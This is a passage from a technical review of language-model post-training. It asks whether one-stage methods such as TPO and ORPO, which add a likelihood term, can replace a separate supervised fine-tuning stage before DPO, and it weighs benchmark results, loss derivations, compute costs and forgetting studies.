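| 40,000 | 39.2 | 45.1 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 64.9 |

TPO leads at every size. Its GSM8K lead over DPO is 15 points with 10,000 prompts but only 5 or 6 with 20,000 or more.

TPO's lead nearly disappears on Arena-Hard. With 10,000 prompts, TPO won 6.7 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 6.1. Dividing a batch differently produced a change more than twice as large as this gap, so the lead could easily be noise. With 20,000 prompts, CPO after SFT beat TPO on this benchmark.

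Saeidi and colleagues also gave the DPO model a larger SFT stage. DPO then reached 49.8 on GSM8K and up to 7.8 on Arena-Hard. TPO still scored higher on GSM8K, at 52.2, but the difference is about 32 of 1,319 questions and could be chance. On this evidence, TPO needs less data than the two-stage method to reach a given score, but it doesn't reach a higher one.

TPO's advantage is clearer on the Mistral-7B base model. Across the four dataset sizes, TPO scored between 4.3 and 7.4 on Arena-Hard, while DPO scored between 0.6 and 1.4. TPO also led by 1.7 to 3.6 points on MixEval-Hard.

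### Learning arithmetic or keeping it

TPO's GSM8K score changes by less than a point between 5,000 and 40,000 prompts, even though one pass over the data takes about 156 updates at the smallest size and 625 at the largest. If the model were learning arithmetic from TPO, more data should have helped. The flat score suggests that the base model could already solve about half of these problems and that TPO left this ability intact, while the SFT stage damaged or hid it.

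The MMLU results support the same conclusion. A few thousand chat answers can't teach a model much general knowledge, so TPO's lead of about 6 points with 5,000 prompts almost certainly reflects a drop in the SFT model's score. TPO did raise the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 52.7 to 57.5 as the dataset grew.

The SFT model seems to have kept most of its arithmetic ability. With 20,000 prompts, it scored 20.3 on GSM8K after SFT and 48.0 after DPO. General chat comparisons are unlikely to teach that much mathematics, so the low score after SFT probably had another cause, perhaps the format of the answers. Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-8B model scored 46.3 after SFT on a larger set of dialogues, so a different SFT stage did much less harm.

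Saeidi and colleagues don't report the base model's score before any fine-tuning, which would settle the question. If it was near 52, TPO taught the model no arithmetic. They also don't give the learning rate of the SFT stage, and a rate that was too high could explain much of the damage.

The earlier version of the paper also tests ORPO, which is a useful check because ORPO is another method that can be used without a separate SFT stage. The table shows MMLU scores for two base models.

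| Training | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.9 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.0 | 57.0 |
| SFT, then TPO | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| ORPO, no SFT | 63.3 | 58.3 |
| TPO, no SFT | 63.2 | 58.4 |

ORPO and TPO use different losses but score almost the same when they start from the base model. TPO after SFT scores about as low as DPO after SFT. The lower scores therefore come from the SFT stage rather than from the lack of TPO's loss. The SFT models had trained on about 200,000 dialogues and the TPO models on 10,000 examples, so the one-stage models may have kept more knowledge just because they trained less.

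Avoiding this damage helps developers. But a model that training had barely changed would also keep its GSM8K and MMLU scores, so these tests can't show that the gold term replaced SFT. Chat benchmarks are better evidence, because a base model has to learn to answer prompts before it can do well on them.

### Chat scores with and without SFT

The earlier version of the TPO paper ran several losses on Mistral-7B from three starting points. The scores are from MT-Bench.

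| Loss | From the base model | After SFT on 200,000 dialogues | After SFT on 10,000 gold completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.94 | 4.20 |
| DPO | 5.45 | 6.64 | 5.33 |
| IPO | 2.06 | 6.43 | 6.41 |
| KTO | 6.21 | 6.48 | 5.30 |
| CPO | 6.30 | 6.20 | 5.89 |
| TPO | 6.22 to 6.66 | 6.66 | – |

These results are the best support for the claim that the likelihood term can replace a separate SFT stage. CPO and TPO, which both include an NLL term, did well when trained directly from the base model, and running SFT first improved their results little or not at all. DPO and IPO, which lack the term, scored below the SFT-only model when trained without SFT. TPO's best score from the base model (6.66) also matched DPO's score after the large SFT stage (6.64), although TPO trained on far fewer examples.

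However, KTO scored 6.21 from the base model without an NLL term, so the term isn't the only way to do without SFT. ORPO scored only 5.47 despite having the term. TPO's range comes from different values of α and β, which Saeidi and colleagues compared on MT-Bench itself, so its best score somewhat overstates its performance.

CPO's result also weakens the case for a separate gold completion. When the competing methods started from the base model, Saeidi and colleagues used the gold completion as the chosen completion. CPO therefore trained the model to imitate the same text as TPO, but with two answers per prompt instead of three. It scored 6.30, which is within the range of TPO's scores.

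### ORPO puts the preference loss inside SFT

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization; Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) makes imitation the main loss and the comparison a correction to it, reversing the usual emphasis. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen replies from a set of chat comparisons. The rejected replies also became more likely, sometimes more so than the chosen ones. They concluded that SFT needs a mild penalty on rejected replies, and that a model trained with this penalty needs no further preference stage.

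Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the typical probability per token of the chosen and rejected completions, or more exactly the geometric mean over their tokens. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The first part is an NLL averaged over tokens. The second compares the odds of the two completions, where the odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. If $p_w$ is 0.5 for the chosen completion and $p_l$ is 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, a ratio of 4, and the comparison adds $\lambda \log 1.25 \approx 0.22\lambda$ to the loss.

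In the gradient, the comparison pushes the chosen completion up with weight

$$\frac{\lambda\,\sigma(\cdot)}{1 - p_w}$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is close to 1 when the model favours the rejected completion and close to 0 when it favours the chosen one. Hong and colleagues write that the denominator strengthens the push when the likelihood is low, but it does the opposite. The factor $1/(1-p_w)$ is 1.25 at a probability of 0.2 and 5 at 0.8.

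By these weights, ORPO as published is mostly SFT with a small correction from the comparison. When both completions have a per-token probability of 0.5, the NLL has $1/\lambda$ times the comparison's weight. Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for Phi-2, so the NLL starts with 4 to 10 times the comparison's weight. In TPO's runs of ORPO on Llama-3 base models, this ratio was about 0.67 if the software averaged the NLL.

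On AlpacaEval 2.0, Phi-2 won 6.35 per cent of comparisons after ORPO, 0.78 after SFT and DPO, and 0.11 after SFT alone. This is a good result for such a simple method, but the baselines were weak. A model that wins about one comparison in a thousand after SFT has hardly learned to answer. The Llama-2 baselines were worse still, as Hong and colleagues couldn't evaluate the outputs of either the SFT model or the SFT-then-DPO model. They count this in ORPO's favour, but it more likely means that something went wrong in the baselines.

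A fairer comparison is with Zephyr-β, a respectable Mistral-7B model that other researchers had trained with SFT and then DPO. Its win rate was 10.99 per cent, compared with 11.33 and 12.20 per cent for two Mistral models trained with ORPO. The standard errors are about one point, so one-stage training on UltraFeedback alone roughly matched the two-stage model, though the two approaches used different data.

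Later work was less favourable. ORPO was designed to make a separate SFT stage unnecessary, but Meng and colleagues found that it did better when they started it from an SFT checkpoint. Saeidi and colleagues also mention this.

### A direct comparison

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared one-stage and two-stage training using the same base model (Llama-3.1-8B) and dataset (UltraFeedback). They used ORPO and a related method, ASFT, whose loss separately raises the likelihood of the chosen completion and lowers that of the rejected one, instead of comparing the two. They tuned the learning rate for each setup and allowed the one-stage runs two epochs, to match one epoch of SFT plus one of preference training. Their AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are adjusted for length.

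| Start | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO with its NLL term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Base | ASFT with its NLL term | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ORPO with its NLL term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| After SFT | ASFT with its NLL term | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ORPO without it | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| After SFT | ASFT without it | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

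Compared with SFT alone, one-stage ORPO improved AlpacaEval scores by 8.1 points, SFT followed by ORPO's preference loss by 17.4, and SFT followed by DPO by 16.7. One-stage training therefore achieved a little under half of the two-stage gain. The standard errors are below one point, so the difference between one-stage and two-stage training is too large to be evaluation noise.

Starting ORPO from the SFT model while keeping the NLL term gave 13.4, slightly less than starting from the base model. The term therefore makes the SFT stage redundant in the narrow sense that a model trained with the term gained nothing from earlier SFT. Pang and colleagues found the same on GSM8K, although they started from a chat model and so removed only an extra round of SFT. The MT-Bench scores for CPO and TPO also fit this pattern.

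But the large improvement came from using SFT first and then dropping the term. SFT is redundant only if the developer keeps the NLL term during preference training, and in this experiment keeping it lowered the score by about 10 points. Keeping it could work better in mathematics, where Pang and colleagues' combined loss clearly beat SFT followed by DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested mathematics too, but only to compare different two-stage methods.

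They expected the NLL term to be unnecessary because ORPO's preference loss already contains one. Its comparison can be rewritten as

$$-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l) + \log\big[p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big]$$

and the first part is indeed the NLL of the chosen completion. This doesn't mean that the loss keeps the chosen completion probable, however, because the last part can cancel the effect. If $p_w$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and $p_l$ from 0.2 to 0.059, the odds ratio stays at 4 and the loss doesn't change. ORPO's preference loss thus has the same freedom as DPO's.

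ASFT's preference loss has only the first two parts, so it does penalise a fall in the chosen completion's probability. When applied after SFT, it scored 7.7 points below ORPO's preference loss. This is another sign that continued imitation can hold back chat performance, although the two losses also differ in other ways.

#### How far this carries over to TPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues left TPO out because it needs three answers per prompt, so the table doesn't test it directly. ORPO trains the model to imitate the chosen completion, while TPO trains it to imitate a better one. The balance between imitation and preference was similar, though. The best one-stage runs used λ = 1, which gives the two equal weight when the per-token probability is 0.5.

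That value of λ, which gave the best result, was also the largest they tried, so a stronger preference loss might have done better. The best learning rate for one-stage ORPO, 10⁻⁵, was also the highest they tried. The true gap between one-stage and two-stage training could therefore be smaller than the gap in the table.

The learning rate may be one cause of the gap. The two-stage runs used 6 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the preference loss, a twelvefold difference, but a one-stage run has to use the same rate for both. One-stage ORPO worked best at a rate suited to SFT, whereas TPO uses a rate suited to preference training. TPO's low rate would help explain why it preserves knowledge so well and gains so little on Arena-Hard.

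These experiments also suggest that TPO's two-stage baselines were weak. With Mistral-7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 2.4 on Arena-Hard after SFT alone on the full UltraChat dataset, 15.9 after SFT and IPO, and 22.3 after SFT and SimPO. Saeidi and colleagues' two-stage DPO model scored at most 1.4, and TPO at most 7.4. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Saeidi and colleagues used much less data, a different version of Mistral, and GPT-4o instead of the benchmark's default judge. Still, beating a DPO model that wins about 1 per cent of comparisons is little evidence of how TPO would do against a well-tuned one.

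### How much SFT is enough

The two-stage method may need far less SFT than developers usually give it. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on between 1 and 100 per cent of UltraChat's 207,865 dialogues, then applied eight preference losses to each fine-tuned model and to the base model. With about 10 per cent of the dialogues, the losses reached at least 95 per cent of their full-dataset AlpacaEval scores. Fine-tuning on even 5 to 10 per cent gave much better results than starting from the base model.

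None of these losses had a separate NLL term, so the experiment measures what SFT adds when nothing in the loss is meant to replace it. The comparison probably makes the base-model runs look somewhat weaker than they are, because they reused settings tuned on the fully fine-tuned model. With very little SFT data, DPO and IPO did best. Both use a reference model, which TPO lacks.

Ten per cent of UltraChat is about 21,000 dialogues, well within the range of gold completions that TPO used. With so little to learn, it is more plausible that a gold term could teach what SFT teaches. But an SFT stage of this size also takes little compute, which weakens the main reason for removing it.

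Saeidi and colleagues' earlier results seem to contradict this. In their MT-Bench experiment, DPO scored 5.33 after SFT on 10,000 gold completions and 6.64 after SFT on 200,000 dialogues, so the small SFT stage was not enough. The likely explanation is again the learning rate, which the paper gives as 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all its models. If that includes the small SFT stage, the rate was a twelfth of that in Gorbatovski and colleagues' SFT runs, and the model would have learned much less from the same number of examples.

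In the later Llama-3 experiments, by contrast, MMLU and GSM8K scores fell, which suggests that SFT changed the model too much. A fair test of TPO would fine-tune the same base model on the same gold completions at several learning rates, keep the model that does best on held-out prompts, and then run DPO on it just as carefully.

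## What merging the stages costs in data, computation and control

TPO requires a gold completion as well as a preference pair for every prompt, so its imitation data and preference data must cover the same prompts. With separate stages, a developer can choose the number of demonstrations and comparisons independently and take them from different datasets.

### A gold completion for every pair

Saeidi and colleagues required half-point gaps between the gold, chosen and rejected completions, which cut UltraFeedback from 60,000 prompts to 40,000. A wider gap between gold and chosen would have left about 10,000. The discarded prompts still had a best answer that an SFT stage could have used.

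Some of this loss is avoidable. TPO did about as well when the gold and chosen completions had equal scores, so a developer could stop requiring a gap between their scores. But the method would still need three answers per prompt. That rules out demonstration datasets such as UltraChat, which have no rejected answers. Ordinary preference datasets have two answers per prompt, so they would work only if the chosen completion were also used as the gold one, which turns TPO into CPO.

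More demonstrations can help, up to a point. When Saeidi and colleagues enlarged the SFT stage before DPO from 10,000 gold completions to 20,000, the MMLU-Pro score rose from 28.8 to 35.8, but with 40,000 it fell to 32.3.

The extra gold completion is expensive only if a person writes it. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison. At those prices, 10,000 TPO examples with one demonstration and one comparison each would cost $11,700 to $16,700. The same 10,000 comparisons with only 1,000 demonstrations would cost $7,200 to $7,700. Using GPT-4o instead, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, so the 9,000 extra demonstrations would add about $20.

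Raghavendra and colleagues also never used the same prompt for both SFT and preference training, because reuse had hurt performance in their early experiments, though they give no figures. TPO has to use the same prompts for both. The two-stage models that Saeidi and colleagues compared it with also used the same prompts for both, which may be another reason those models scored poorly.

These restrictions come from TPO's loss and don't apply to joint training in general. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024), for example, draws demonstrations from one dataset and preference pairs from another in a single run.

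### Counting passes

Training on a completion takes a forward pass to compute its log-probability and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. If a forward pass is 1 unit, each completion takes about 3 units for the model in training and 1 unit for a frozen reference model, which needs only the forward pass. The table gives the computation per prompt for one epoch, assuming that all completions have the same length.

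| Training | Trained completions | Reference passes | Cost | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on gold, then DPO | 3 | 2 | 11 | 1, then 2 |
| SFT on gold, then a reference-free loss | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| DPO with NLL on gold, one stage | 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| DPO with NLL on chosen, one stage | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| TPO | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| CPO, one stage | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

TPO takes 18 per cent less computation than SFT followed by DPO, entirely because it drops the reference model. SFT followed by a reference-free loss such as SimPO's takes as much computation as TPO, because the model has to process the gold completion in either case. Merging the stages does not by itself reduce the number of passes through the model, but it avoids the work of setting up and monitoring a second run.

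Imitating the chosen completion takes less computation than imitating a separate gold completion, because the preference loss already needs the chosen completion's log-probability. CPO therefore uses a third less computation than TPO, and it reaches a similar MT-Bench score when training starts from a base model.

Dropping the reference model saves a smaller share of the computation with gradient checkpointing, which Hugging Face's TPO trainer uses by default. Checkpointing discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them during the backward pass, so each trained completion takes about 4 units. TPO then needs 12 units, 14 per cent less than the 14 needed for SFT followed by DPO.

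A developer saves much more computation by training on less data. SFT on 200,000 examples takes 600,000 units, while TPO on 10,000 prompts takes 90,000. But a developer who keeps both stages can also use a small SFT set. SFT on 1,000 demonstrations followed by DPO on 10,000 pairs takes 83,000 units, slightly less than TPO.

#### Memory

Saeidi and colleagues list the need to load two models at once among DPO's drawbacks, but they report no measurements of memory or run time. In a common mixed-precision set-up with AdamW, each parameter of the model being trained needs about 16 bytes for weights, gradients and optimiser state, whereas each parameter of the frozen second model needs 2. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the frozen copy adds about 16 gigabytes to 128, an increase of about an eighth. TPO may use some of the memory it saves by omitting this copy, because it processes three completions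 per prompt where DPO processes two.

Developers can run DPO without keeping a separate reference model in memory. They can compute the one fixed number it supplies for each preference pair before training, then unload it. Alternatively, they can use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, so switching off the added weights recovers the reference model.

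#### Measured run time

Merging can also make training slower. Fernando and colleagues found that training Llama-3-8B on a weighted sum of the DPO and SFT losses took up to 58 per cent longer than running the two stages in sequence. They attribute this to computing two different objectives in every step. However, the merged run apparently went through both datasets in each of its four epochs, while the sequential run split four epochs between the two datasets, so much of the extra time was probably spent on additional training.

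### One learning rate and one stopping point

A merged run has to use one learning rate, but the SFT stages described earlier used rates 12 to 20 times higher than those used in the preference training that followed. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of the company's fine-tuning service, recommends a rate for DPO that is lower than for SFT and typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

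For TPO, Saeidi and colleagues searched only learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Raising α doesn't make up for a low learning rate, because under AdamW it mainly changes the direction of the updates. A developer could start with a high learning rate and a large α and lower both during training, but that would recreate the two stages inside one run.

A shared learning rate isn't always a problem. Fernando and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for everything, and their joint runs did well. They trained with LoRA, which usually tolerates higher learning rates than training all the weights.

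The two losses may also need different amounts of training. Preference training can begin to harm the model's answers, as in the DPO runs that peaked after a few epochs and then declined, while imitation is still improving them. With separate stages, a developer can choose the best SFT checkpoint and then decide when to stop preference training. In a merged run, both kinds of training have to stop at the same point.

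#### What the SFT checkpoint is good for

The SFT checkpoint helps a developer find which stage caused a problem. In Saeidi and colleagues' two-stage runs, for example, the checkpoint shows that the low GSM8K scores arose in the SFT stage. If a merged run ends with poor arithmetic, the developer has to train again with different settings to learn which loss caused it.

Saving the SFT model also reduces the computation needed for tuning. Trying ten settings of the preference loss on the same prompts takes 83 units per prompt with one SFT stage and ten DPO runs, or 63 with a reference-free loss. Ten TPO runs take 90, because each one starts from the base model and repeats the imitation. TPO also adds α to the settings that need tuning, and TPO-L adds the margin γ, which Saeidi and colleagues say takes considerable effort to set.

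Finally, the SFT model can supply the answers for on-policy preference pairs, which a base model rarely writes well enough.

### The argument from forgetting

The best argument for merging is that a model trained on two objectives in turn tends to lose some of what it learned from the first. Fernando and colleagues measure this with a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$f_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda f_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

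They prove that for some datasets, sequential training never gets close to the minimum of this sum, however long the two stages last. Their alternative, ALRIGHT, randomly picks one of the losses at each step, with probability λ of picking DPO. After $T$ steps, its expected distance from the minimum is at most on the order of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, which approaches zero as training continues. Both proofs assume a simplified model in which training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features.

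The proof for sequential training uses an example with a single parameter, where the losses simplify to

$$f_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \log\!\left(1 + e^{5+\theta/2}\right), \qquad f_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \log\!\left(1 + e^{-\theta/2}\right)$$

The DPO loss always falls as θ decreases, and the SFT loss always falls as θ increases.

| θ | DPO loss | SFT loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.01 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
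| −5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |

With equal weights, the best compromise is θ = −5. Training starts at 0, and a long DPO stage pushes θ far below −10. An equally long SFT stage then pushes it back to 0 or higher, where the average loss is at least 0.27 above the minimum. The proof puts DPO first, the reverse of the usual order, but the example is symmetrical, so SFT followed by DPO would leave the same gap if the reference model were unchanged.

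The result is weaker than it sounds, because θ passes through −5 on its way back up, and stopping the SFT stage there would have given the best compromise. Developers routinely choose how long each stage lasts. The example also needs two datasets that pull θ in opposite directions. Fernando and colleagues found some signs of such conflicts in their real data, but nothing as extreme as in the proof.

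#### Sequential and joint training of Llama-3-8B

For their main experiment, Fernando and colleagues took demonstrations from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of answers written by GPT-4, and preference pairs from a dataset of human judgements about chatbot replies. They compared SFT followed by DPO with the weighted sum, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, which trains on whichever loss is further from its best value after weighting. Finding those best values takes two separate training runs beforehand. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo judged the model's answer better than the dataset's preferred reply. Each range covers three settings of the balance between the losses.

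| Training | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 to 73.2 | 57.2 to 65.6 |
| Weighted sum of both losses | 72.3 to 73.5 | 81.9 to 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7 to 75.5 | 85.8 to 88.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 to 74.2 | 83.8 to 86.6 |

The MMLU differences are small. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which compares many studies of forgetting, rates the forgetting in this study as low, at about 2 per cent on MMLU. It lists a drop of about 10 per cent in a study of continual fine-tuning.

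The win rates differ by about 19 to 31 points, far more than chance would explain. ALRIGHT gives the fairest comparison with sequential training, because it also trains on one loss per step and appears to have taken the same number of steps. Forgetting of general ability can't be the main cause of the gap, given the MMLU scores. More likely, DPO made the sequential model lose GPT-4's style of answering, which the joint runs kept training on and which a GPT-4 judge may well favour. The sequential model's answer about what goes in a fishing tackle box, for example, begins "Lures for fish. And stuff." In one published example, the judge preferred ALRIGHT's answer about keeping coffee grounds fresh, which is several times as long as the reference reply and recommends an airtight container twice.

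The DPO stage may also have erased more than usual of what the model learned in SFT, because its learning rate was five times the highest rate that Thinking Machines recommends.

The result still suggests that continued imitation can protect what a model learned from demonstrations. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the NLL term after SFT, chat scores fell. One difference is that their model imitated the chosen completions from the preference pairs, while Fernando and colleagues' model imitated GPT-4's answers from another dataset. This fits the earlier evidence that imitation helps only when the text is better than what the model already writes.

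None of this supports skipping SFT. The joint runs used a reference model that had already been through four epochs of SFT on the same demonstrations, so they didn't save that stage's computation. Developers can also reduce forgetting while keeping the stages separate. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* lists two ways: averaging the weights of different checkpoints and mixing in examples the model generated itself.

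### The case for a small SFT stage

Raghavendra and colleagues asked how a developer with a fixed number of annotated examples should divide them between SFT and preference training. They fine-tuned base models of up to 8 billion parameters in over 1,000 runs, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction-following and school mathematics. For each budget, they used 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of the examples for SFT and the rest for DPO.

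With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. As the number of examples grew, the best results came from giving preference data a larger share. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT worked about as well as training on 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT, so a poor split could waste three-quarters of the data.

However, DPO without any SFT barely improved the smaller base models on any task. The larger ones eventually improved at summarisation and instruction-following, but only modestly at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. In one experiment, using 1,000 of the 10,000 examples for SFT fixed most of it, and they report gains of 15 to 20 per cent on analytical tasks such as GSM8K. KTO showed the same pattern as DPO.

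To find the cause, they read 50 of the answers to GSM8K problems. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when prompted for step-by-step working in a set format. DPO alone got the model to show some working but didn't teach it the format, whereas a small amount of SFT did. Lowering β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, helped slightly. This suggests that part of the problem was that DPO kept the model close to a reference model that doesn't show its working.

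TPO might avoid the cold start, since it has no reference model and its gold term trains the format directly. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't test a loss with an NLL term, so their results don't settle whether it does. But they showed that the SFT stage TPO would replace can be very small. If 1,000 demonstrations are enough to teach the format, most of the 10,000 gold completions in a TPO run of the same size may be unnecessary for teaching it.

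A useful test would train two models on the same 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs. One would train on the demonstrations first, and the other would mix them into preference training through an NLL term. Any difference between the models would come from when they imitated the demonstrations, not from the amount of data.

### What developers do now

Recent pipelines keep a separate imitation stage, and many have more than one. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from a stronger one in a long distillation stage, followed by a short DPO run. The developers then alternate reinforcement learning with short SFT stages on carefully chosen examples, using SFT to introduce particular skills and reinforcement learning to sharpen them. They also average the weights of checkpoints from different stages, which a single merged run would not allow.

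Developers of image generators use a similar order. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) examined ten technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026, and all ten describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning, typically with DPO as part of the second stage. The SFT stage usually ends by merging several specialised models, such as one for photorealism and one for rendering text. These systems are only indirect evidence about language models, but their developers could also have merged the two stages.

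Some developers use both SFT and an NLL term. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with SFT, then with DPO plus an NLL term on the chosen completion, weighted by 0.2. The term stabilises preference training here but does not replace the SFT stage.

Advice to users also favours a short SFT stage. Thinking Machines recommends starting DPO from a model whose outputs already resemble the preference data, and suggests using either light SFT or on-policy pairs to ensure this. Even Hugging Face's example script for TPO starts from Qwen3-0.6B, which is already instruction-trained.
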